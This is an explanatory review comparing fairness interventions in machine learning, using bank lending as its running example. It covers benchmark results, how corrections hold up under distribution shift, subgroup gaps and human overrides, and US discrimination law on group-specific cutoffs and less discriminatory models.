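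The output correction did much worse when the researchers measured how often a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The ordinary model did so 81.2 percent of the time, and one method that adds a fairness penalty during training matched that figure at every demographic parity limit they tried. The output correction reached only 68 to 70 percent because it produces yes-or-no decisions, which discard most of the ranking. If loan officers will use the scores to make the final decision, a penalty during training may suit the bank better.

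It is also unclear which stage loses less accuracy on images. Han and colleagues tested only in-processing methods on photographs of faces, where they found some very large gaps. One model predicted whether a celebrity's photo had the label "attractive", and its rates of positive answers for men and women differed by 52 percentage points, compared with 17 on Adult. In 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues used both in-processing and post-processing on face images, but they compared each method only with others from the same stage. Cruz and Hardt left images and text for future work.

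### When the goal is equally reliable scores

The answer may also change with the fairness criterion. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested close to 400 variations on ten datasets, aiming for a form of predictive parity in which a score means the same chance of repayment in every group. It measured how far the scores were from the true rates in the worst-served group.

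The study sorted the methods by how much group data each one needs. Some need none, while others need group labels for a small sample used to tune the model, for that sample and the training data, or for every new applicant. Methods that need labels for every new applicant had the lowest error on seven of the ten datasets with boosted trees, and on eight with neural networks. The method that most often had the lowest error simply gave the model the group label as an input. When no group data was available, specialized methods were no more consistent than tuning the model for accuracy. Adjusting all scores at once mainly helped the largest group, which was rarely the worst served.

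Accuracy varied little across the methods, so achieving this kind of fairness reduced accuracy little. The choice of learning algorithm often mattered more than the intervention. On the six census datasets, boosted trees were more accurate on average than neural networks, whichever method each used. They also had smaller errors in the worst-served group for the same amount of group data.

Hsu and colleagues also described earlier research showing that output correction and constrained training can produce very different decisions for the same person, even when both target the same fairness criterion. Two methods can therefore cost a bank the same amount but lead it to lend to different people.

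### How settings change the rankings

Before 2025, benchmark studies often tried to name a single best method. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on in-processing methods and concluded that HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between predictions and group membership, had the best trade-off.

*Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reused the code and got a less definite answer. The researchers varied the learning rate, the size and shape of the network, and the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each update. On Adult, HSIC did best with the original settings, but two other methods matched or beat it under different settings. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to train properly, while two adversarial methods that had not stood out before gave good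 fairness scores.

Results also depended on the dataset. HSIC compares pairs of people within a batch, so it performed worse on small datasets with small batches. Han and colleagues had averaged over mostly large datasets, which hid this weakness. After a search over settings, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on the German credit data.

This study covered only in-processing, so it doesn't contradict the finding that output correction works best. Cruz and Hardt also tried 50 settings for every method, so their result avoids the worst of this problem. But the problem does undermine papers in which researchers tuned their own method carefully and ran competing methods with default settings.

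Ganesh and colleagues also measured a drawback that accuracy doesn't capture. They collected models with similar accuracy and counted how many people received different predictions from different models. On the Adult dataset, this happened to 17 percent of people under ordinary training, 28 to 42 percent under most fairness methods, and 47 percent under adversarial debiasing. For these people, the decision depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed.

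A newer comparison, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to favor pre-processing. It tested methods from every stage and averaged the results over four learning algorithms. Each gap below is the average of the differences between men and women in true and false positive rates. COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants.

| Method | Stage | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
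|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 84.9% | 8.6 | 64.6% | 25.9 |
| Correlation tuning | Pre-processing | 84.5% | 3.7 | 65.1% | 5.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | In-processing | 84.1% | 11.7 | 65.0% | 32.9 |
| Equalized-odds correction | Post-processing | 82.6% | 2.6 | 60.9% | 2.8 |
| Changing decisions near the cutoff | Post-processing | 77.6% | 11.8 | 64.7% | 4.6 |

Correlation tuning, which adjusts statistical relationships in the training data, removed most of the COMPAS gap with no loss of accuracy. The equalized-odds correction reduced the gap further, but accuracy fell by almost 4 points. This comparison has both of the flaws Cruz and Hardt identified, so it does not refute them. The correction aims for exact equality while correlation tuning leaves a larger gap, and the averages include weaker learning algorithms. A fair test would correct the most accurate model until its gap matched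 correlation tuning's 5.1 points.

The table shows that two methods from the same stage can behave very differently. On Adult, one output correction had the smallest gap and the other had the largest. Adversarial debiasing widened the gap in error rates on both datasets, although on Adult it cut the difference in positive decisions from 18 points to 5.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models could replace these methods. They described each person in words, gave a model 16 labeled examples and asked for a prediction. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, this approach was less accurate and usually less fair than conventional methods. Four stronger models, including GPT-5, did not reverse the result on the Adult dataset.

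Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because their test data had equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. When Li and colleagues switched from balanced samples to natural proportions, the measured gap in positive decisions more than doubled on average.

### Using several stages at once

Bias can enter at several points, and methods can be combined to correct it at each one. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested 9 methods alone and in 50 combinations on four datasets, using logistic regression throughout. On average, using more methods made models fairer but less accurate. There were many exceptions, and adding a method sometimes made a model less fair.

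Combining more methods also made a model more likely to score well on both fairness and performance. But the researchers left every method at its default settings, so a combination may do better simply because its parts were poorly tuned. The result therefore does not establish that combining stages beats a single well-tuned method.

The 2026 evidence is mixed. When Zhang, Li and colleagues combined fairness training with a later correction, the result usually fell between those of the two methods used alone. They suggested that the effects do not necessarily add up because training changes what a model learns about people, while correction adjusts only its final probabilities.

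Li and colleagues tested a different kind of combination, MAAT, which trains one model for accuracy and another for fairness and merges their predictions. It had the smallest gap in error rates between racial groups on Adult, at 1.7 points, and lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. On COMPAS it left a gap of about 12 points between men and women, more than twice the gap left by correlation tuning. A bank would have to test such a combination on its own data.

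### Who bears the cost

A small loss of overall accuracy can hide a large loss for one group. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argued in 2023 that many fairness methods reach equality by levelling down, which means making better-off groups worse off, and that researchers rarely measure or justify this. The three proposed setting minimum standards for every group instead of minimizing the gap between groups.

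In the bank example at the start, equal opportunity allows the bank to close the gap between true positive rates of 80 and 60 percent by refusing 140 more reliable payers in group 0. A minimum true positive rate of 80 percent would rule this out and require the bank to approve 100 more reliable payers in group 1. The bank could leave group 0 alone. It would probably also make more bad loans, which would harm both the bank and the borrowers who cannot repay.

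The usual measures do not distinguish these two outcomes, since the gap is zero in both. Ghai and colleagues found that fairness methods could make results worse for some groups, especially the privileged one, and called for measures of the effect on each group. Cruz and Hardt's main comparisons plot overall accuracy against the gap, so they show which method is most accurate at a given gap but not which groups gained or lost.

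Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani reported more hopeful results in 2021. They studied programs in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that had limited places and used models to decide who should get help. Adjusting the selections after training made them substantially fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy.

Suppose, for example, that a program has 500 places and everyone near the cutoff has a similar score. It replaces 20 people in group 0, who each have a 62 percent chance of needing help, with 20 people in group 1, who each have a 58 percent chance. On average, it reaches 0.8 fewer people in need. The loss grows if the program has to go further down the list, so it depends on the size of the original gap and how many people score near the cutoff.

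This answers the claim that fairness always greatly reduces accuracy, but it only partly answers the objection to levelling down. When places are limited, a place denied to one person goes to another. But a bank has no fixed number of loans, so it can refuse reliable payers in one group without approving anyone in the other. Exact equalized odds had this effect in the earlier worked example, but a small tolerance can help. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 5 points let the decision maker stop randomizing and use the full accuracy of every group's scores.

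### What engineers use

Post-processing did best in the largest comparison but seems to be the least popular. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 GitHub projects that used fairness software. Over 70 percent were for learning or exploration. Among the 60 with a practical purpose, in-processing made up 44.8 percent of the correction methods in use, pre-processing 37.9 percent and post-processing 17.2 percent. In-processing is also the most common in research papers, and post-processing the least.

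The sample is small and excludes private code, so it may not represent banks or hospitals. It also doesn't explain the order. Many organizations lack the group labels that post-processing usually needs, and Cruz and Hardt noted that popular packages did not let users choose how large a gap to allow.

Many of these engineers may not have compared the stages. Das and colleagues found that only about 17 percent of the practical projects directly used a measure of fairness between groups. Most used basic quantities, such as counts of false positives, from which engineers can calculate a fairness measure themselves. In online discussions about the software, users often asked which method to choose and how to check whether it had worked.

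## Which corrections last when conditions change?

Cruz and Hardt tested their models on people from the same surveys that supplied the training data. A bank that expands into another state, or keeps the same model through a recession, will apply its model to people who differ from those in its records. Researchers call this distribution shift, and it can reopen a gap that a correction had closed. Corrections can also fail if the model keeps information that engineers thought they had removed, or if loan officers ignore its advice.

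### New places and later years

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, created the census prediction tasks that Cruz and Hardt later used. They trained boosted trees in one state to predict who earned more than $50,000, set separate cutoffs by race to achieve demographic parity there, and tested the models in the other 49 states. Accuracy and the racial gap in positive prediction rates varied widely across states, and a model that achieved parity in its training state could fail to do so in another.

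Corrections held up much better over time. The researchers also trained models on national data from 2014, using learned fair representations, the reductions approach or an output correction, and tested them on data from each year through 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gaps stayed almost constant with all three methods.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Some gaps between black and white patients and between men and women changed over the decade. These models had no fairness correction, but a correction fitted to the 2013 gaps could have gone out of date.

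Whether a correction survives depends partly on the fairness criterion. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyzed what happens when only the base rates change. They assumed that reliable payers in each group look the same as before, and so do defaulters, but that their proportions differ. A given cutoff then produces the same true and false positive rates as before, so equalized odds and equal opportunity survive. Demographic parity may not, because

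approval rate = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Suppose a bank approves 80 percent of reliable payers and 30 percent of defaulters in group 0, and 90 and 40 percent in group 1. If the base rate, the share of reliable payers, is 70 percent in group 0 and 50 percent in group 1, the bank approves 65 percent of each group, which satisfies demographic parity. If a recession then lowers group 1's base rate to 40 percent, the bank approves only 60 percent of that group, and a 5-point gap opens without any change to the model. Had group 0's base rate also fallen by 10 points, both approval rates would be 60 percent. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a classifier that does better than chance can keep demographic parity only when the changes in base rates happen to balance in this way. Ding and colleagues could not explain why the gaps they measured were so stable from 2014 to 2018, but one possibility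 is that base rates barely moved or moved together.

Moving a model to a new place often changes more than base rates. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to identify skin conditions using 12,024 cases from two US states. Its accuracy differed by 1.05 percentage points between the best- and worst-served age groups, but by 12.86 points among patients in Colombia. The Colombian patients were older on average and had a different mix of conditions, and the images differed too.

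That model had no fairness correction, but the researchers corrected a second one, which predicted whether patients would spend more than three days in intensive care. They trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units at the same medical center. Correcting its outputs for equalized odds across age groups reduced the gap in error rates almost to zero in the general units. In the cardiac units, the same correction widened the gap from 5 to 16 points. Patients there differed in their other illnesses and treatments, so the error rates the correction relied on no longer applied.

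Corrections made during training can fail in the same way. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the protected attribute, the training method and its settings. Several methods closed the gaps between groups on the Boston data with little loss of performance. The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another 3, fairness in Boston only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere.

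Removing information about patients' groups held up better on outside data. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), compared training methods across 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Adversarial training that removed this information left the smallest average gap between groups. The study also found that, when only the Boston data was used to choose a model, choosing the one that retained the least group information worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

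Changing the data is no safer. Engineers sometimes add records from other places to help a group poorly represented in their own data. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care data, notes that the results are unpredictable because the larger sample helps but the mismatch between sources hurts.

### Information that debiasing leaves behind

Some methods try to remove all trace of a person's group, so that nobody who later uses the data or the model can act on it, but this is hard to do. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar words close together. When software learns them from ordinary text, they pick up associations between occupations and gender. Debiasing methods adjusted the numbers so that, for instance, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

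Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two such methods in *Lipstick on a Pig* and concluded that both mostly hid the bias. The supposedly neutral words largely kept their old distances from one another, so "nurse" could still be close to other jobs that people associate with women. The researchers could recover the gender information from these distances.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found a similar weakness in adversarial training. They trained text classifiers alongside an adversary that was trained to infer a writer's demographic group from the classifier's internal representation of the text. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations identified the group much more accurately. This happened across several tasks, datasets and attributes. A likely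 reason is that the adversary had to learn from a representation that kept changing, while the new classifier learned from a fixed one.

It is therefore better to check for remaining information by training a new classifier after the correction. Yang and colleagues did this with their X-ray models, and the models from which the classifier recovered the least information were often the fairest on outside data. Removing information can help even when some of it remains.

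This problem mainly affects adversarial training and pre-processing methods that transform features. Group-specific cutoffs avoid it because they don't depend on hiding anyone's group.

### Later training

Leftover associations matter more if someone trains the model again. In 2022, Ryan Steed and colleagues reduced bias in pretrained language models and then fine-tuned them on two classification tasks. The early correction did little to reduce discrimination by the final classifiers. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained more of that discrimination than bias in the pretrained models did. Fine-tuning rewards accuracy on the new examples, so if most of the nurses in those examples are women, the model can relearn to associate nursing with women.

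An earlier study, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), had more hopeful results. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to reduce bias on one or more tasks, replaced its final layer, and fine-tuned it on another task with no further correction. They reported that the early correction could still reduce bias in the final model. The tasks were detecting hate speech, detecting toxic comments, predicting occupations from short biographies, and working out whom a pronoun refers to.

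The two studies' results may differ because the 2020 team trained against known biases in particular tasks, while Steed and colleagues tried to correct a general-purpose model. Both studies predate current chatbots, so they are weak evidence about how today's much larger models would behave.

Corrections made early are the most likely to be undone by later training. A bank can avoid this by adjusting the cutoffs it applies to the model's scores after all training is finished. But if a vendor then retrains the model, its scores change and the old cutoffs may no longer close the gap between groups.

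### Groups nobody checked

A model can satisfy demographic parity by race and by sex and still treat some combinations of the two very differently. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of four subgroups:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 30 | 70 | 50% |
| Group 1 | 70 | 30 | 50% |
| Overall rate | 50% | 50% | |

Separate audits by group and by sex can find no gap even when there is one in a subgroup defined by both. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2017) compares this to drawing electoral districts so that a biased result looks fair. Checking every subgroup quickly becomes impractical, because an auditor could define 59,048 subgroups by fixing one or more of ten yes-or-no attributes.

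Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is as hard as the standard learning problem of finding a rule that predicts slightly better than chance. If a subgroup has an unusual approval rate, membership in it helps predict the model's decisions. The problem is hard in the worst case, but ordinary learning software often does well enough in practice. Kearns and colleagues therefore proposed a training method similar to the reductions approach, in which an auditor repeatedly looks for the subgroup with the worst violation and the learner adjusts the model.

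This problem can occur at every stage. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes experiments from 2019 in which reweighting, adversarial debiasing and output correction often satisfied the fairness constraint for broad groups but left substantial gaps between subgroups.

Output corrections may need a separate cutoff for each subgroup, with enough people in each to set it. Small groups make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's output correction to the COMPAS data. With logistic regression, it seemed to widen the largest gap in positive prediction rates between racial groups from 54.5 to 71.4 percentage points. But the test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Among groups with at least 30 people, the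 correction narrowed the gap from 38.5 to 18.7 points.

### When people override the model

*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) showed that fair recommendations can lead to unfair decisions if people follow them selectively. Suppose loan officers working alone approve 60 percent of reliable payers in group 0 and 50 percent in group 1. The bank gives them a model that would approve 70 percent in both groups. If they follow it only for group 0, the gap grows from 10 to 20 percentage points.

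A model can protect against this if its recommendations never widen the original gap, whichever ones people follow. In this example, a model that approves 55 percent of reliable payers in both groups would meet this condition. If officers followed it for only one group, the gap would fall to 5 points. But if officers always followed the recommendations, this model would approve fewer reliable payers in both groups than the other model would.

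It is easier to guarantee that a model's recommendations won't make decisions less fair when people's own decisions are less fair to begin with. If the officers already approved 60 percent in both groups, any model with a different rate could open a gap when they followed it for only one group. The analysis proved that when people's own decisions are perfectly fair, only trivial recommendations are guaranteed not to make them less fair.

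No stage of correction avoids this problem, because people make their decisions after the model produces its output. The concern is realistic, since Kentucky judges overrode bail recommendations more often for black defendants. A bank whose officers have discretion should therefore measure gaps in their final decisions as well as in the model's recommendations.

### When lending changes the borrowers

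A fairness rule can harm the people it is meant to help even when a bank applies it exactly as intended. Liu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that nobody can foresee such a rule's long-term effects without modeling what happens after each decision.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying gains 20 points on average, while one with a 50 percent chance loses 25. If the bank closes an approval gap between groups by lending to many people with a 50 percent chance, it will probably lower their group's average score and make future loans harder for its members to get.

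Liu and colleagues proposed choosing loans to raise the disadvantaged group's average score. In this example, the bank would lend to anyone in the group with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. If it needs an 82 percent chance to break even, it would make less profit but help more borrowers. This approach depends on an accurate model of how lending decisions affect scores. They assumed that a refusal doesn't change an applicant's score on average, but acknowledged that this may be wrong where being turned down seriously reduces someone's later chances.

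*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) introduced a training method to limit harmful long-term effects. The method uses historical data on what happened after an earlier model's predictions instead of an assumed model of those effects. A bank could use this method only if it had tracked its applicants for long enough.

The stage at which a bank applies a fairness correction matters little here. A model trained for demographic parity and one corrected afterwards affect borrowers in the same way if they approve the same people. Lending also changes who can repay later, so the bank's own decisions can cause the distribution shift that makes its correction out of date.

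### Re-estimating the cutoffs

The best argument for output correction when conditions change is that it is easy to redo. The bank has to re-estimate only a few numbers, while retraining under a constraint requires a full set of labeled examples and much more computation.

For demographic parity, the bank doesn't even need to wait for repayments. Asiaee and Aryan developed a method that uses only new applicants' features and groups:

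1. Estimate each group's new base rate. In the recession example, group 1's approval rate fell to 60 percent while its true and false positive rates stayed at 90 and 40 percent. Its new base rate must be (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 40 percent.
2. Adjust the scores. If the base rate falls from 50 to 40 percent, the odds of repayment fall by a third, so a score of 0.6 becomes 0.5.
3. Find cutoffs that give both groups the same approval rate, and choose the rate with the fewest expected errors.

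They tested this on the Adult income data after changing the groups' base rates. When the new base rates were 20 and 25 percent, the method reduced the gap from 14.9 points to 0.4 and lowered accuracy by half a point. When they were 15 and 40 percent, it reduced the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The researchers constructed these shifts to fit their assumptions, so a real change could be harder to correct. In a separate test on artificial data, equalizing approval rates without adjusting the scores worked almost as well. But achieving demographic parity in that test widened the equalized-odds gap from about 3 points to 15.

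A recent benchmark also supports correcting outputs when training data differ from real data. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) trained models on synthetic records with enough noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data, then tested them on real records. Across four datasets and 12 privacy levels, output corrections generally gave the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy. Reweighing also reduced gaps but often lowered accuracy more, while the reductions approach preserved accuracy but left larger gaps. The output corrections had an advantage because the researchers tuned them on real records that the other methods did not use. A bank could gain the same advantage by collecting a small sample of current data.

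Re-estimation can still widen a gap. Narla found that setting cutoffs on the same records used to train a random forest widened a gap in predicted student results from 23.5 to 36.3 points. Setting them on separate records reduced it to 0.7 points. In three of four cases where the original gap was below 5 points, the correction made it wider. Engineers should therefore test a correction on new data before using it.

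Updates also need to account for groups. Davis and colleagues recalibrated their surgical models whenever predictions became less reliable for the whole population, which happened six times for readmissions. These updates closed some gaps between groups and widened others.

Equalized odds is harder to restore than demographic parity when more than base rates have changed, because the bank needs new outcomes to measure error rates. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, those outcomes took 18 to 24 months to appear. If the score no longer separates good borrowers from bad ones, new cutoffs cannot fix it, and the bank would have to retrain the model.

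Yang and colleagues did not test output corrections, so their study does not show whether adversarial training would do better than refitting cutoffs at each hospital. A hospital that lacks current outcomes or group labels cannot refit its cutoffs for equalized odds, so it may do better with a model trained to retain less information about patients' groups.

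## Which corrections does the law allow?

Output corrections usually require knowing each new applicant's group, and the law may not let a bank use that information even if it has it. The two main kinds of claim under US discrimination law are disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more, without sufficient justification. A bank that leaves a racial gap in its approvals risks a disparate-impact claim, but using race to close the gap risks a disparate-treatment claim.

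The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black applicants than white ones, and the company had not shown that they predicted performance at work. The Court held that they violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, even without proof of bad intent. Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991:

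1. A worker shows that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the same need and that the employer refuses to adopt.

These rules also cover software. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organization, cites a federal court decision that let disparate-impact claims proceed against Workday, which sells tools for screening job applicants. The plaintiff had applied for more than a hundred jobs through those tools without success.

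### Separate cutoffs

Group-specific cutoffs can give two applicants with the same score different decisions because of their race. In 1991, Congress amended Title VII to forbid employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban was a response to how state employment agencies used the General Aptitude Test Battery in the 1980s when referring people to employers. Many agencies reported each person's percentile within his or her own racial group, so a black applicant and a white applicant with different raw scores could receive the same reported score. The statute doesn't define "employment-related test," so lawyers can dispute whether the term covers a score computed from a résumé.

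Lenders face a broader rule in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and forbids creditors to consider race or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. Section 1981, a civil rights provision from 1866, also prohibits intentional racial discrimination in private contracts, including loans. A US lender would therefore find it very hard to defend the separate cutoffs in Hardt and colleagues' credit study.

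Using a protected trait can be illegal even when it improves predictions. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city department had required women to pay about 15 percent more than men into the pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but still found a violation, because Title VII protects individuals and many women would not live as long as the average woman. The same reasoning could rule out the most successful method in Hsu and colleagues' tests, which gave the model the group label.

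*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after discovering a racial gap in test results. In 2003, the city of New Haven gave firefighters promotion exams. For the rank of lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58 percent), compared with 6 of 19 black candidates (32 percent) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20 percent). All ten candidates who could be promoted immediately were white. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment.

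The firefighters won by five votes to four. The majority held that an employer may take a race-conscious step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact. However, the majority said that an employer may consider how to make a test fair to all races while designing it. A correction made before anyone receives a score is therefore easier to defend than one that takes away a result people already have.

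*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) made race-conscious selection riskier. The Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully considered applicants' race. The majority reasoned that because places were limited, favoring some applicants by race necessarily disadvantaged others. It also warned universities not to try to achieve the same result indirectly, although they could consider what an applicant wrote about how race had affected her life. The decision concerned the Constitution and the statute covering recipients of federal funds, so it does not directly govern a private lender or employer. But Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in a concurrence that Title VII, which prohibits employment discrimination, uses very similar language to that statute.

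### Training with the attribute, deciding without it

In constrained training, engineers can use group labels to train a model that never sees a new applicant's group. In *Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (2018), Zachary Lipton, Alexandra Chouldechova and Julian McAuley challenged the idea that this avoids treating people differently by group. They argued that the model can still do so through other features that reveal the group, though less accurately if those features reveal it only partly.

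Their main illustration was an artificial hiring dataset in which employers had hired on work experience alone. Men had more experience on average, and women tended to have longer hair. When the researchers trained a model to narrow the hiring gap between men and women, it gave higher scores to applicants with long hair, although hair length was irrelevant to the job. This helped some long-haired men and hurt some short-haired women.

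A lending example shows why this is inefficient. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and a bank approves 500 in group 0 and 380 in group 1. Each group also has 200 applicants just below the cutoff, all equally likely to repay. If the bank could use the group label, it could reach demographic parity by approving 120 of the borderline applicants in group 1. Without the label, the model might favor people who speak a certain language at home, which applies to 80 percent of the borderline applicants in group 1 and 20 percent of those in group 0. The bank would then approve 160 more people in group 1 and 40 more in group 0, bringing both totals to 540. It would make 200 risky loans instead of 120 to close the same gap. It would also refuse 40 borderline applicants in group 1 because they don't speak that language at home.

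Lipton and colleagues concluded that openly using the protected attribute is better for closing a gap between groups. Separate cutoffs for each group lose less accuracy and do not reorder people within a group according to irrelevant traits. But they are the most exposed to a disparate-treatment claim, so the law discourages the method that is more accurate and easier to inspect.

The argument is weaker when a constraint stops a model from relying on group membership or a proxy for it. In Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample, the constrained model relied on payment records, so nobody gained or lost because of an irrelevant trait. Whether a constrained model discriminates by proxy therefore depends on what it learned. An engineer can check this by finding the applicants whose decisions changed and seeing which features they share.

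### Changing the data or choosing another model

Many lawyers consider it safer to correct the data, or to choose a less discriminatory model from several equally accurate ones. The final model applies the same rule to everyone, and no applicant can show that a different race would have changed her result. Developers also make these changes before anyone has been scored, which fits the distinction in *Ricci*.

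This reasoning covers some pre-processing methods but not others:

| Correction | Stage | Needs a new applicant's group? | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | Post-processing | Yes | Treats equal scores differently by group |
| Disparate impact remover | Pre-processing | Yes | Replaces a score with a rank within the group |
| Reweighing | Pre-processing | No | Uses group labels to build the model |
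| Constrained training without the group as an input | In-processing | No | May favor people through proxies |
| Choosing among equally accurate models | After training | No | Developers choose with group results in view |

The disparate impact remover is very close to the scoring practice that Congress banned in 1991. Calling it pre-processing would not help an employer who applied it to test scores. Reweighing avoids this problem, but it still gives past applicants' files more or less weight because of their race, so a strict court might object to its purpose.

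*Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) is a useful precedent for choosing among models. Nassau County, in New York, had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a police exam with less disparate impact. It gave candidates a test with 25 parts and, after examining the results, counted only nine of the parts. This preserved much of the exam's ability to predict job performance while reducing its disparate impact on black candidates. White and Latino candidates sued. A federal appeals court ruled for the county because the county had scored everyone the same way. The court also held that wanting to reduce a disparate impact is not the same as intending to discriminate against others.

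The decision supports a bank that picks the fairer of two equally accurate models, but it predates *Ricci*. Nassau County chose the nine parts after candidates had taken the test, much as New Haven discarded its exams after seeing the results. A bank would have a stronger case if it compared models on past data and settled on one before scoring new applicants.

Courts have recently allowed some neutral rules that officials adopted partly for their racial effects. A selective public high school in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students at each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2024. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas dissented. Alito argued that the lower court had effectively allowed intentional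 discrimination as long as it was not too severe. Choosing a neutral model is therefore legally safer than using separate cutoffs, but some justices would look closely at why a developer chose it.

Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models. Many models can be about equally accurate but make different decisions, so a company that deploys the first one it finds may cause a disparity it could have avoided with little loss of accuracy. The duty is less clear when the fairer model is somewhat less accurate, as in the Upstart investigation. Title VII and the old version of Regulation B did not settle how much accuracy a company must give up.

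A search can also find a model that only looks fairer. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 5 points, and the errors in measuring those gaps are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of the 100 measurements will be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so that model will appear to have almost no gap. When real models are tested on the same people, their measurement errors are correlated, which makes this effect smaller but does not remove it. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas raised a similar problem in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), and argued that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model cannot work and that courts will need some standard of reasonable effort. A bank should at least measure the chosen model's gap again on people whose data was not used to choose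 it.

### How scholars read the cases

Legal scholars disagree about whether using a protected attribute to build a fairer model counts as disparate treatment. Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law does not forbid every use of race within an algorithm. For example, a model could use race to determine which other facts to rely on, if a fact predicts the outcome well for one group and badly for another. A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision gives this view some support. It let judges consider a criminal risk score that took sex into account, partly because including sex made the score more accurate. *Manhart* weighs against it in employment, so whether the argument succeeds may depend on the setting.

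Pauline Kim gave a different defense in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argued that applicants have no right to be judged by a particular model, so removing bias from a model before using it takes nothing from them. New Haven's firefighters had studied for an exam and earned results under announced rules, whereas a loan applicant has no such claim to last year's scoring formula. On this view, many corrections are ordinary model building and need no special justification. The argument works well for reweighing or choosing among models, but not for separate cutoffs, because an applicant just below her group's higher cutoff can show that she would have received a loan under the other group's cutoff.

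In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent accepted that some fairness constraints are affirmative action but thought the law could still allow them. He drew on *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), in which the Supreme Court upheld voluntary affirmative-action plans under Title VII. The Court has not overruled either decision, but the Harvard decision has made his constitutional argument harder to defend.

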